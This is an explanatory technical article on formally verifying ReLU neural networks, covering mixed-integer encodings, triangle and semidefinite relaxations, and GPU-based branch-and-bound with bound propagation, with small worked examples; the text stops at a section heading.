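# Semidefinite relaxations inside branch-and-bound and mixed-integer verification of neural networks

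## The verification problem, exact search and two ways to relax it

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement for every input in a given set, not only for the inputs tested. Some requirements concern safety. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and proved, among other things, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Much of the research instead concerns robustness to adversarial examples, which are images whose pixels have been altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer. An attack algorithm may find an adversarial example, but its failure to find one does not prove that none exists. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite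 relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, note that new attacks soon defeated seven defences published at a single 2018 conference.

A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample. An incomplete verifier computes one lower bound on how far the network stays from violating the property, and returns "unknown" when that bound is not positive. Many complete verifiers split the problem into subproblems and run an incomplete verifier on each. A tighter bound settles more subproblems early, but it may take longer to compute.

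Most verifiers build their bounds from linear functions. Semidefinite programs (SDPs), which are convex optimisation problems whose unknown is a matrix, can give much tighter bounds but take much more computation. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile inside a search depends on how the search works and on what each kind of bound leaves out.

### The minimum to bound

Each layer of the networks considered here multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), to every entry of the result. The last layer omits the ReLU and outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. For an input of true class i and a rival class j, the margin is the score of i minus the score of j.

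The verification problem is to minimize this margin over all allowed inputs. If the minimum is positive, no allowed input gives class j a higher score than the correct class, and the property holds. If it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. A classifier with ten classes gives nine such problems per image. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) showed in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that extra layers at the end of the network can express any Boolean combination of linear inequalities on the outputs, so the sign of one minimum also decides whether such a combination holds.

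Two sets of allowed inputs are especially common. The ℓ∞ set is a box containing every x whose coordinates are each within ε of those of the original image. The ℓ2 set is a ball containing every x whose Euclidean distance from the original is at most ρ. Every pixel can change by the full ε at once in the box, whereas in the ball a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. Linear inequalities describe the box exactly but not the ball, and verifiers that rely on linear functions typically enclose the ball in a box when they compute bounds. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *SDP-CROWN* that this can make the bounds much looser, because in n dimensions the corners of the enclosing box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball is.

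The ReLUs make the minimum hard to find. Without them, the margin would be a linear function of the input, and De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, give closed formulas for minimising such a function over a box or a ball. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem with ReLUs is NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on every network.

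### An exact encoding with binary variables

Consider a single neuron with input s = w·x + b and output z = max(s, 0), and suppose that a preliminary calculation has shown s to lie between l and u. These limits are the neuron's preactivation bounds. If l ≥ 0, the neuron always passes its input on unchanged. If u ≤ 0, it always outputs zero. In both cases it acts as a linear function and causes no difficulty. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable, and it needs special treatment. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe it with one extra variable a, which may only be 0 or 1:

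z ≥ 0,  z ≥ s,  z ≤ u·a,  z ≤ s − l(1 − a),  a ∈ {0, 1}

When a = 0, the first and third conditions force z = 0, and the second then requires s ≤ 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth force z = s, and the first then requires s ≥ 0. The five conditions therefore hold together exactly when z = max(s, 0). With one binary variable for each unstable neuron, the verification problem over a box becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), for which mature commercial solvers exist.

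This worked far better in practice than the worst case suggests. Tjeng and colleagues tested a convolutional network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ε set to 0.1 and pixel values from 0 to 1. For every test image, they either found an adversarial example or proved that none exists. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the images and took 3.5 seconds per image on average. The network has 4,804 ReLUs, but on average only 121 of them were unstable. A second network with the same architecture but trained differently averaged 546 unstable ReLUs and 136 seconds per image. Solving time depended much more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the size of the network.

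Preactivation bounds determine which neurons count as unstable. Interval arithmetic computes these bounds by propagating a range for each neuron layer by layer. This takes very little computation, but the ranges grow too wide in deeper layers. Solving a linear program for each neuron gives tighter ranges but takes longer. Tjeng and colleagues therefore begin with intervals and use linear programs only where a tighter range could still prove a neuron stable. When they used linear programs from the start on the 4,804-ReLU network, the average time rose from 3.5 to 7.8 seconds, and the search visited exactly as many subproblems as before. Weaker bounds, computed over all valid images rather than over the small box, raised the average number of subproblems from about 2 to 650 and the average time to 58 seconds.

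### The triangle relaxation

If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the MILP turns into an ordinary linear program, which solvers handle quickly. The variable a then drops out of the description. The condition z ≤ u·a sets a minimum for a, the condition z ≤ s − l(1 − a) sets a maximum, and some value of a satisfies both exactly when

z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

Together with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s, this inequality defines a triangle in the (s, z) plane with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU on [l, u]. Ruediger Ehlers used this relaxation in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) to speed up an exact search. Reluplex had used a looser set, with the constant upper bound z ≤ u in place of the sloped one.

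Every evaluation of the network satisfies the relaxed conditions, so the minimum of the linear program is at most the true minimum. The difference, called the relaxation gap, comes from points that the triangle allows and the ReLU does not. At s = 0, for example, the ReLU outputs 0, but a triangle on the interval from −1 to 1 allows any output from 0 to 0.5. Many verifiers simplify further with linear bound propagation, which keeps one line above and one line below each unstable neuron and passes the resulting linear functions backwards through the layers, without calling an LP solver.

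Solving the linear programs more carefully does not help much. For *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that layer-by-layer relaxations of this type can give. A wide gap remained between the perturbations that these bounds could rule out and those with which attacks succeeded. The team concluded that the whole family of methods faces an inherent barrier.

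The triangle is the best convex set when only the range of s is known. But s is a weighted sum of earlier values, each with its own range, and Tjeng and colleagues had already noted that further inequalities could exploit those ranges. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), Tjandraatmadja and colleagues got past the barrier with a tighter relaxation that still treats one neuron at a time. Semidefinite relaxations get past it by linking neurons.

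### The semidefinite relaxation

Raghunathan and colleagues begin from a description of the ReLU that has no binary variable:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ Wx + b,  z(z − Wx − b) = 0

For each neuron, the equation forces z to equal either zero or the neuron's input, and the two inequalities select the larger. Only the equation is nonlinear, because it multiplies unknowns together. Lifting replaces each product with its own variable. The vector v collects 1, x and z, and the matrix P = vvᵀ contains all their pairwise products. If P[z²] denotes the entry for z², P[xz] the entries for the products of x with z, and P[z] the entry for z itself, the equation becomes P[z²] = W·P[xz] + b·P[z], which is linear in P.

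A matrix of the form vvᵀ has rank one and is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. The set of rank-one matrices is not convex, so Raghunathan and colleagues drop the rank condition and keep only semidefiniteness. The result is an SDP whose minimum is again a valid lower bound on the true minimum. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, explain where the relaxation gap comes from. A semidefinite matrix of higher rank is a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which resembles a separate candidate evaluation of the network. The relaxed problem imposes the ReLU equation only on the sum, so an error in one piece can cancel an error in another.

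Neither relaxation is tighter in every case. For a single neuron, the triangle is at least as tight. If s lies between −1 and 3, for example, then at s = 1 the triangle allows outputs up to 1.5 and the SDP allows outputs up to about 1.62. With several neurons, the SDP can be tighter. Raghunathan and colleagues consider the neurons ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with the two inputs in a box. When both inputs range from −1 to 1, the outputs add up to at most 2. The triangle relaxation, which handles each neuron separately, allows a sum of 3, while the SDP allows about 2.41. The difference can grow with the size of the network. For one hidden layer of m neurons with d inputs and random weights of ±1, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the largest sum of outputs is at least md/2 under the triangle relaxation and, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m under the SDP.

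Their experiments show a similar difference on trained networks. On an MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, again at ε = 0.1, the SDP failed to certify 20% of 1,000 test images, and the triangle relaxation failed on 97%. An attack caused errors on 15%, so the SDP came close to the best possible result. The comparison is fair because interval arithmetic gives exact preactivation bounds when a network has only one hidden layer. On a four-layer network, the SDP failed on 18% and the triangle relaxation on 100%, but both used loose interval bounds, and tighter ones might have helped the triangle relaxation. On a third network, trained specifically to suit the triangle relaxation, the difference almost disappeared, at 20% against 22%. On a typical input, only 20% of that network's hidden neurons were unstable, meaning that they switched between active and inactive, compared with 75% in the first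 network, and the SDP helps most when many neurons are unstable.

It scales poorly to large networks because the matrix P has a row and a column for every neuron. Chiu and colleagues say that solving time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, and that even the best solvers with hardware acceleration cannot handle networks of more than about 10,000 neurons in reasonable time.

### Branch-and-bound

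Early complete verifiers came from different research communities and looked quite different. Reluplex and Ehlers's tool Planet extended solvers for logical formulas, while Tjeng and colleagues used MILP. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet are special cases of branch-and-bound, a standard method for finding global minima. MILP solvers also use branch-and-bound internally.

The search starts with the whole problem as the first node of a tree. The verifier solves a relaxation there to get a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the property holds and the search ends. If not, the verifier can run the real network on an input taken from the relaxation's solution. If the margin at that input is negative, the input is a counterexample and the search stops. Otherwise, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the node in two. In one child, the neuron is active,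 so s ≥ 0 and z = s, and in the other it is inactive, so s ≤ 0 and z = 0. The neuron is linear in both children and no longer contributes to the relaxation gap. The verifier bounds each child, discards those with a positive bound and keeps splitting the rest, often starting with the node whose bound is lowest. The property holds once no nodes are left.

This procedure must terminate because no path down the tree splits the same neuron twice, so with n unstable neurons a path has at most n splits. Once all n are split, every neuron is linear and the node is a convex problem with no relaxation gap. There are at most 2ⁿ such endpoints and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 nodes in total. The argument assumes that the bounding method enforces the split conditions, s ≥ 0 or s ≤ 0. Some combinations of active and inactive neurons correspond to no input, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fast and Complete*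 that linear bound propagation can stay undecided on such an empty node because it ignores these conditions. Checking those endpoints with a linear program restores the guarantee of termination.

A verifier can also split the set of inputs instead of splitting on neurons, but this becomes difficult for images, which have hundreds or thousands of input dimensions. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, reported that splitting on ReLUs succeeded on convolutional networks with high-dimensional inputs, where earlier methods frequently failed.

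Search trees are usually tiny but occasionally enormous. On a 400-neuron MNIST network, the solver used by Tjeng and colleagues settled more than half of the test images without branching, but one image took 103,481 nodes. A tighter bound helps little on the easy images, where a looser bound that is faster to compute already suffices, so any savings come from the hard ones.

### Two neurons on a disc

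A small example shows how the two relaxations behave inside a search. Chiu and colleagues illustrate the looseness of linear bounds with the function −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the unit disc, the set where x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. Adding a constant turns it into a verification problem: prove that

1.5 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) > 0

everywhere on the disc. The true minimum lies at x₁ = x₂ = 0.707 and equals 1.5 − 1.414 = 0.086, so the property holds, though not by much.

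Each coordinate ranges from −1 to 1 on the disc, so both neurons are unstable, and the upper side of each triangle is the line (x + 1)/2. Replacing both ReLUs by their lines gives a linear lower bound on the original function. The minimum of a linear function g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + h on the unit disc is h minus the length of the vector (g₁, g₂), so every node is easy to check by hand.

| Node | Assumptions | Function to minimise on the disc | Lower bound | Outcome |
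|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.5 − (x₁ + 1)/2 − (x₂ + 1)/2 | 1.5 − 1.707 = −0.207 | split on x₁ |
| 2 | x₁ ≤ 0 | 1.5 − (x₂ + 1)/2 | 0.5 | discard |
| 3 | x₁ ≥ 0 | 1.5 − x₁ − (x₂ + 1)/2 | 1 − 1.118 = −0.118 | split on x₂ |
| 4 | x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 1.5 − x₁ | 0.5 | discard |
| 5 | x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 1.5 − 1.414 = 0.086 | discard |

The linear method needs five nodes. At the first node, the relaxation's minimum lies at the same point as the true minimum, x₁ = x₂ = 0.707. Each line gives 0.854 there, while the ReLU gives 0.707, and the two errors add up to the gap of 0.293. Each line is exact at x = 1, but both coordinates cannot equal 1 at the same point on the disc, and two separate triangles cannot represent this restriction.

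The SDP can express it, because the condition x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 carries over directly to the matrix as P[x₁²] + P[x₂²] ≤ 1. The rest takes only a few steps, which follow a proof by Raghunathan and colleagues. For neuron i, the ReLU equation is P[zᵢ²] = P[xᵢzᵢ]. Semidefiniteness implies that the square of P[xᵢzᵢ] is at most P[xᵢ²] times P[zᵢ²], and combining the two gives P[zᵢ²] ≤ P[xᵢ²]. Semidefiniteness also implies that the square of P[zᵢ] is at most P[zᵢ²]. The squares of P[z₁] and P[z₂] therefore add up to at most 1, which means that P[z₁] + P[z₂] is at most √2. The SDP's lower bound is 1.5 − 1.414 = 0.086, exactly the true minimum, and the search ends at its first node. (Chiu and colleagues prove a general version for one layer of ReLUs on a ball centred at zero.)

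The SDP's advantage in this example comes entirely from the round shape of the input set. If the allowed inputs filled the whole box from −1 to 1, the property would be false, since the function equals −0.5 at the corner where both coordinates are 1. The linear bound would also be −0.5, so a semidefinite bound could not improve on it. In larger networks, the weights can couple neurons even when the inputs form a box, as in the pair ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

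In the two-neuron example, the SDP needs one node and the linear relaxation needs five, but this count leaves out how long each node takes. Tjeng and colleagues ran their exact search on the 500-neuron network that the triangle relaxation had failed on. With a limit of 20 minutes per image, the search left 30.8% of the test images uncertified, while the SDP left 20% of its sample of 1,000 uncertified. In the experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues, however, an SDP took about 25 minutes on average, longer than the exact search's limit, and a linear program took about 5 minutes. At those speeds, five linear nodes take as long as one semidefinite node, so the two methods would tie on the two-neuron example. Linear bound propagation on GPUs has since made linear bounds much faster to compute, so one SDP may now take longer than five of them.

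## How branch-and-bound moved to linear bounds on GPUs, 2018 to 2026

The branch-and-bound verifiers of 2018 solved a linear program at every node. By 2021, the fastest ones had dropped the LP solver and computed linear bounds for hundreds of nodes at once on a GPU. These bounds were at first looser than those an LP solver would have given. Researchers gradually recovered the lost tightness, then added constraints that go beyond the triangle relaxation.

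### A linear program at every node

Bunel and colleagues divided a branch-and-bound verifier into three parts. The search strategy picks the next node, the branching rule splits it, and the bounding method computes a lower bound for each child. Seen this way, one part can change while the others stay the same. Planet, for instance, built its linear relaxation once, before the search began. Bunel and colleagues kept Planet's triangle relaxation and its splits on ReLUs, but recomputed all preactivation bounds at every node, which makes the triangles smaller. A node then took 1.69 seconds on average, compared with 0.0015 seconds in Planet, and the new verifier still clearly outperformed Planet on the ACAS Xu networks. (Planet was written in C++ and the new verifier in Python, so the bounds may not explain the whole difference in time per node.)

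The team's best verifier split the input set. It used a fast but loose method to estimate how much splitting each input dimension would raise the bound, then solved linear programs only for the most promising split. This needed about a tenth as many nodes as always halving the longest side of the box. The verifier settled 98.4% of 188 ACAS Xu properties within an hour each, while Reluplex settled 79.3% within two hours, so on these small networks the better bounds were worth the extra time per node.

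Image classifiers were harder. Bunel and colleagues developed the BaBSR rule for choosing which ReLU to split, but they noted that the time to solve each linear program can rise sharply with the size of the network. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists results for three convolutional networks, called Base, Wide and Deep, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. The networks have between 3,172 and 6,244 ReLUs, and each was tested on 100 properties with a limit of one hour per property. On Base, the LP-based verifier with BaBSR took 2,368 seconds and 1,021 branches on average, or more than two seconds per branch, and it ran out of time on 36% of the properties.

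LP solvers also run poorly on GPUs, which are fast only when they can apply the same simple operation to a lot of data at once. Linear bound propagation consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, so it runs well on GPUs.

### One backward pass

A deliberately redundant network from Xu and colleagues is small enough to follow by hand. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and two neurons that both receive x. With a constant of 0.1 added, the margin is

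0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The true margin is 0.1 for every input, so the property holds. A verifier that relaxes each neuron separately cannot account for the two outputs cancelling.

The pass starts at the output, where the margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. The verifier first replaces each unstable ReLU by a line. For a neuron whose input s lies between l and u, it can use either side of

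αs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

where the slope α is any number from 0 to 1. The sign of the neuron's coefficient decides which side to use. If the coefficient is positive, a smaller output means a smaller margin, so the verifier takes the lower line. If it is negative, the verifier takes the upper line. In the example, the first neuron has coefficient +1 and becomes αx, and the second has coefficient −1 and becomes (x + 1)/2.

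The margin now has a lower bound that is linear in the inputs of the last hidden layer. Each of those inputs is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the verifier multiplies its row of coefficients by the weight matrix and adds the bias terms to the constant. It repeats both steps for each earlier layer until it reaches the network's input. The result is a function a·x + c that lies below the margin for every allowed x.

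The minimum of such a function has a closed form. Over a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε, it equals a·x₀ + c minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a. Over a ball of radius ρ, the last term is instead ρ times the Euclidean length of a. In the example, the function is

0.1 + αx − (x + 1)/2 = −0.4 + (α − 0.5)x

and its minimum between −1 and 1 is −0.4 − |α − 0.5|.

This procedure is called CROWN, after a 2018 method. It needs preactivation bounds l and u for every unstable neuron, and it can also compute these by treating the neuron's input as the network's output. The verifier does this layer by layer, computing one lower and one upper bound for each neuron. De Palma and colleagues warn that these calculations can easily become the slowest part of the bounding step.

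### Tuning the slopes

Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, because the line αs never rises above the ReLU. For positive s, αs is at most s, and for negative s, it is at most zero. The choice of α therefore affects only how tight the bound is. In the example, α = 0 and α = 1 both give −0.9, while α = 0.5 gives −0.4.

Xu and colleagues introduced α-CROWN, in which the verifier searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. The verifier can stop after any number of steps and still have a valid bound. With the best slopes and fixed preactivation bounds, this bound equals the optimum of the linear program with triangle relaxations, which in the example is also −0.4.

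The α-CROWN bound can even be tighter than the linear program's. An LP solver needs fixed preactivation bounds l and u, because the problem would not be linear if they could vary. In α-CROWN, the slopes in early layers also affect the preactivation bounds of later layers, so the same gradient steps can shrink the triangles and improve the final bound. In one illustration by Xu and colleagues, the optimised bound soon became tighter than the solution of a linear program built from unoptimised preactivation bounds. A new linear program built from the improved preactivation bounds was slightly tighter still, but required running an LP solver.

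### Many nodes at once

The Fast and Complete verifier of Xu and colleagues keeps a pool of unsettled nodes. In each round it takes a batch (up to 400 nodes for the Base network and 200 for the other two), splits every node on one ReLU, and bounds all the children in parallel on a GPU. It discards children with a positive lower bound and returns the rest to the pool. It uses 100 gradient steps to tighten the bounds at the root and 10 at later nodes.

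On the easiest group of Base properties, the LP-based verifier had averaged 585 branches and 522 seconds. With the same branching heuristic, Fast and Complete averaged more than four times as many branches (2,589) but finished 44 times as fast, in 12 seconds.

Xu and colleagues also tested batching and slope optimisation separately:

| Method | Easy Base properties | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| LP at every node | 522 s | 2,855 s |
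| Batches, slopes not optimised | 587 s | 2,999 s |
| Optimised slopes, one node at a time | 94 s | 287 s |
| Both | 12 s | 82 s |

To be useful in branch-and-bound, linear bounds had to be nearly as tight as those from the linear program, as well as fast to compute. Without optimised slopes, they were so loose that the search made little progress, however many nodes the GPU processed in a batch.

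De Palma, Bunel and others also used GPUs, but with a Lagrangian decomposition that splits the linear program into one small problem per layer, each with a closed-form solution, and uses multipliers to make neighbouring layers agree. They report that one GPU can solve several hundred linear programs at once this way. As with the slopes, any values of the multipliers give a valid bound, so the verifier can stop early. Xu and colleagues say the method usually needs hundreds of iterations to approach the LP optimum. In their comparison, it was about as fast as Fast and Complete on the hardest Base properties (628 seconds against 634), but much slower on Deep (230 seconds against 82).

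### Split constraints without an LP solver

Fast and Complete still needed an LP solver in reserve, because its backward pass ignores the split conditions. Suppose the verifier splits the first neuron in the example and looks at the active child, where x ≥ 0. The first neuron now outputs exactly x, and the function becomes

0.1 + x − (x + 1)/2 = −0.4 + 0.5x

The backward pass minimises this over the whole interval from −1 to 1 and gets −0.9 at x = −1, which is outside the child. The split has made the bound worse than the parent's −0.4.

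β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, corrects this by adding one term for each split neuron. In an active child, where s ≥ 0, the verifier adds −βs with some β ≥ 0. This term is zero or negative for every input in the child, so it cannot raise the function above the true margin there. For inputs outside the child the term is positive, and it lifts the function exactly where the minimum does not count. In an inactive child, where s ≤ 0, the term is +βs. Any β ≥ 0 therefore gives a valid bound, and the verifier tunes β by gradient ascent together with α. During the backward pass, the new term only adds a number to the neuron's coefficient, so a pass takes about as long as before.

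In the active child above, the function becomes −0.4 + (0.5 − β)x, and β = 0.5 restores the bound to −0.4. The full tree has seven nodes:

| Node | First neuron | Second neuron | Linear function | Bound with β = 0 | Bound with best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsplit | unsplit | −0.4 (with α = 0.5) | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | active | unsplit | −0.4 + 0.5x | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| 3 | inactive | unsplit | −0.4 − 0.5x | −0.9 | −0.4 |
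| 4 | active | active | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | active | inactive | 0.1 + x | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| 6 | inactive | active | 0.1 − x | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| 7 | inactive | inactive | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Nodes 5 and 6 show why Fast and Complete had to call an LP solver. Both neurons receive the same input, so one can be active and the other inactive only at x = 0. With β = 0, the bound for these two nodes stays at −0.9 even though no neurons are left to split. Setting β = 1 for the first neuron raises the bound to 0.1, and the property holds.

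Wang and colleagues proved that, for fixed preactivation bounds, the best α and β give the optimum of the linear program with split constraints. If no input satisfies the splits, the bound can grow without limit, and the verifier discards the node as soon as it is positive. Branch-and-bound with β-CROWN is therefore complete without an LP solver.

The effect is easiest to see on the Deep network, where two verifiers used the same branching heuristic. Fast and Complete averaged 2,455 branches and 106 seconds, while β-CROWN averaged 205 branches and 6 seconds. On Base, the average time fell from 695 to 226 seconds, and the share of properties that timed out from 17% to 6%.

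On Base, again with the same heuristic, β-CROWN examined about 500 times as many branches as the LP-based verifier in a tenth of the time, although the figures come from different machines and the LP-based search often hit the time limit. β-CROWN took less than half a millisecond per branch. Wang and colleagues also stopped their search early to use it as an incomplete verifier, and its average verified accuracy was higher than that of a GPU-based SDP verifier.

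### What a child node takes from its parent

A child node can reuse its parent's slopes and multipliers, which remain admissible after a split and so give a valid bound immediately. The new β needs a sensible first value, because β = 0 can make the bound worse than the parent's, as nodes 2 and 3 show. Suppose the parent used the lower line αs for the split neuron, with coefficient A. Setting β = (1 − α)A in the active child, or β = αA in the inactive child, reproduces the parent's linear function exactly. In node 2 this gives β = 0.5. Gradient ascent then starts from the parent's bound and can improve on it.

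Deciding when to compute preactivation bounds is harder. Wang and colleagues compute them once, at the root, and then update only the range of the neuron just split. Recomputing all of them at every node would give tighter bounds, but the team found it too slow for the networks in its experiments. Exploring more nodes with looser bounds worked better on most of those networks.

In node 2 of the example, x lies between 0 and 1. Recomputing the second neuron's range there would show that the neuron is always active, which would raise the bound to 0.1. The same holds for node 3, so the search would end after three nodes instead of seven. Bunel and colleagues had found that recomputing ranges was worthwhile on the ACAS Xu networks, compared with keeping the root's relaxation for the whole search. Wang and colleagues concluded the opposite for larger networks, where their verifier processed each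 node much faster.

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) is designed to get the tighter ranges with less computation. Bound propagation already produces linear inequalities that relate neurons to the network's input, and the method uses them as constraints to tighten the bounds of other neurons during branch-and-bound. In node 2, the inequality x ≥ 0 would be enough to show that the second neuron is stable.

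### Constraints beyond the triangle

At each node, β-CROWN is still subject to the barrier that Salman and colleagues described, since it relaxes every neuron separately. One way past the barrier is a tighter relaxation of single neurons, like that of *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. De Palma and colleagues built a GPU verifier on such a relaxation, which can contain exponentially many constraints, by keeping only a small active set of them. The comparison in *Beta-CROWN* includes three GPU verifiers that all used BaBSR on the Base network:

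| Bounding method | Average branches | Average time | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian decomposition (triangle) | 195,480 | 808 s | 20% |
| Active sets (tighter than the triangle) | 12,005 | 382 s | 7% |
| β-CROWN (triangle) | 509,609 | 226 s | 6% |

The tighter relaxation needed 94% fewer branches than Lagrangian decomposition and less than half the time. β-CROWN was faster still, although it needed more than 40 times as many branches. Wang and colleagues attribute the tighter relaxation's slower speed to the extra computation that its active sets need and the difficulty of implementing them efficiently.

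Multi-neuron constraints restrict the outputs of several neurons together. For the earlier pair ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with outputs z₁ and z₂, the inequality z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2 rules out the sum of 3 that separate triangle relaxations allow. PRIMA, an incomplete verifier from 2021, computes such inequalities for small groups of neurons. Wang and colleagues compared it with their own method, β-CROWN with branching, on a small convolutional network and 1,000 MNIST images. Plain bound propagation proved 15.8% of the images robust, PRIMA proved 59.8% at 42 seconds per image, and β-CROWN with branching proved 72.7% at 7 seconds per image. Attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 73.2%.

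The two approaches can also work together. MN-BaB, a complete verifier that Ferrari, Müller and colleagues presented in 2022, adds multi-neuron constraints to the bounds inside branch-and-bound, using a mechanism similar to the one for splits. To bound −z₁ − z₂ from below, for example, the verifier adds γ(z₁ + z₂ − 2) with some γ ≥ 0. The added term is never positive for values the network can produce, so the bound stays valid. Raising γ from 0 to 1 improves the backward pass's bound from −3 to −2, the true minimum. In this small case the answer follows directly from the constraint, but in a deep network the same kind of inequality can tighten the relaxation of a hidden layer far from the output.

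*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which extends this to any linear cut. MILP solvers generate cuts automatically from the exact encoding with binary variables and have long used them to shorten their searches. GCP-CROWN takes these cuts from a MILP solver and gives each one a multiplier in the backward pass, so the GPU can use them at every node. The paper combined the method with branch-and-bound and reported the best performance to date on several benchmarks. It also acknowledges that a general-purpose solver does not exploit the structure of neural networks, and that cuts designed for them might be stronger and faster to find.

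BICCOS, a method from 2024, gets its cuts from the search tree itself. Whenever the verifier discards a node, it has shown that no counterexample satisfies all of that node's splits, and it can write this as an inequality on the binary variables. The two-neuron problem on the disc gives an example. There the verifier discarded the node where the first neuron is active (a₁ = 1) and the second is inactive (a₂ = 0). Every counterexample must therefore satisfy

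a₁ + (1 − a₂) ≤ 1

An inequality that involves fewer splits excludes more, so BICCOS tries to drop the splits that were unnecessary for the proof. With only the second neuron fixed as inactive, the lower bound on the disc is still 0.5, so the cut shrinks to a₂ = 1 and applies everywhere in the tree. By symmetry, the discarded node with the first neuron inactive gives a₁ = 1. With both cuts, the linear relaxation at the root is exact and its bound is 0.086, the value that the SDP reached at its first node. The linear method had to search to find these cuts, but in a larger tree it could reuse them at many other nodes.

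The verifier α,β-CROWN, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, now combines these methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes it as using GPU-based bound propagation and specialised branch-and-bound, building on α-CROWN, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. It handles convolutional and residual networks, Transformers and many activation functions besides ReLU. It still requires a licence for Gurobi, a commercial LP and MILP solver, on certain benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) also describes a newer technique in the tool that reduces the number of subproblems. This technique cut problem size and total running time by over 50% on neural Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controlled system is stable.

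### Which neuron to split

A verifier can also shrink the tree by choosing better splits, without tightening any bound. BaBSR roughly estimates how much splitting each unstable neuron would raise the lower bound, then picks the neuron with the highest estimate. The estimate is quick to compute but can be wrong.

Some researchers trained a graph neural network to choose the split instead. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, this cut an LP-based verifier's average time on the Wide network from 3,326 to 1,642 seconds, and the share of properties that timed out from 50% to 19%. De Palma and colleagues point out that such a network takes a lot of computation to train. Their alternative, filtered smart branching (FSB), uses a quick heuristic to pick the few best candidates, then selects the split that helps most by computing actual bounds for the children of each candidate. Computing these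 extra bounds is practical only because each one takes so little time.

Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN with both rules:

| Network | Branches, BaBSR | Branches, FSB | Time, BaBSR | Time, FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 509,609 | 208,018 | 226 s | 118 s |
| Wide | 217,691 | 116,913 | 118 s | 78 s |
| Deep | 205 | 41 | 6.1 s | 5.7 s |

On Base and Wide, FSB roughly halved the number of branches and saved a large part of the time. On Deep, it removed 80% of the branches but saved almost no time, because the search was already short and processing its nodes took only a small part of the running time.

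Research on branching continues, partly because the search trees remain large. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that verifiers rely heavily on heuristics to prune impossible subproblems and limit how many they create. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) argues that scalability depends on choosing the neuron whose split most reduces the total relaxation error.

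A false counterexample can help to find that neuron. When a relaxation gives a negative bound, it also gives an input at which the relaxed margin is negative, even if the true margin there is positive. At that input, the verifier can compare each neuron's line with its real output. A neuron with a very wide triangle may have no error there, in which case splitting it would not help remove the false counterexample. The direction of the error also matters, because the backward pass uses only one line for each neuron, upper or lower, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient.

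Better branching and faster bounds both make it harder to justify the extra computation an SDP needs. If a linear method needs only a few dozen nodes, as on Deep, a tighter bound can save few of them. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which verifies control systems that contain neural networks, still describes the state of the art as linear bounds combined with branch-and-bound, with GPUs processing subproblems in parallel and β optimised alongside α.

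## First attempts to split a semidefinite relaxation, 2020 and 2021

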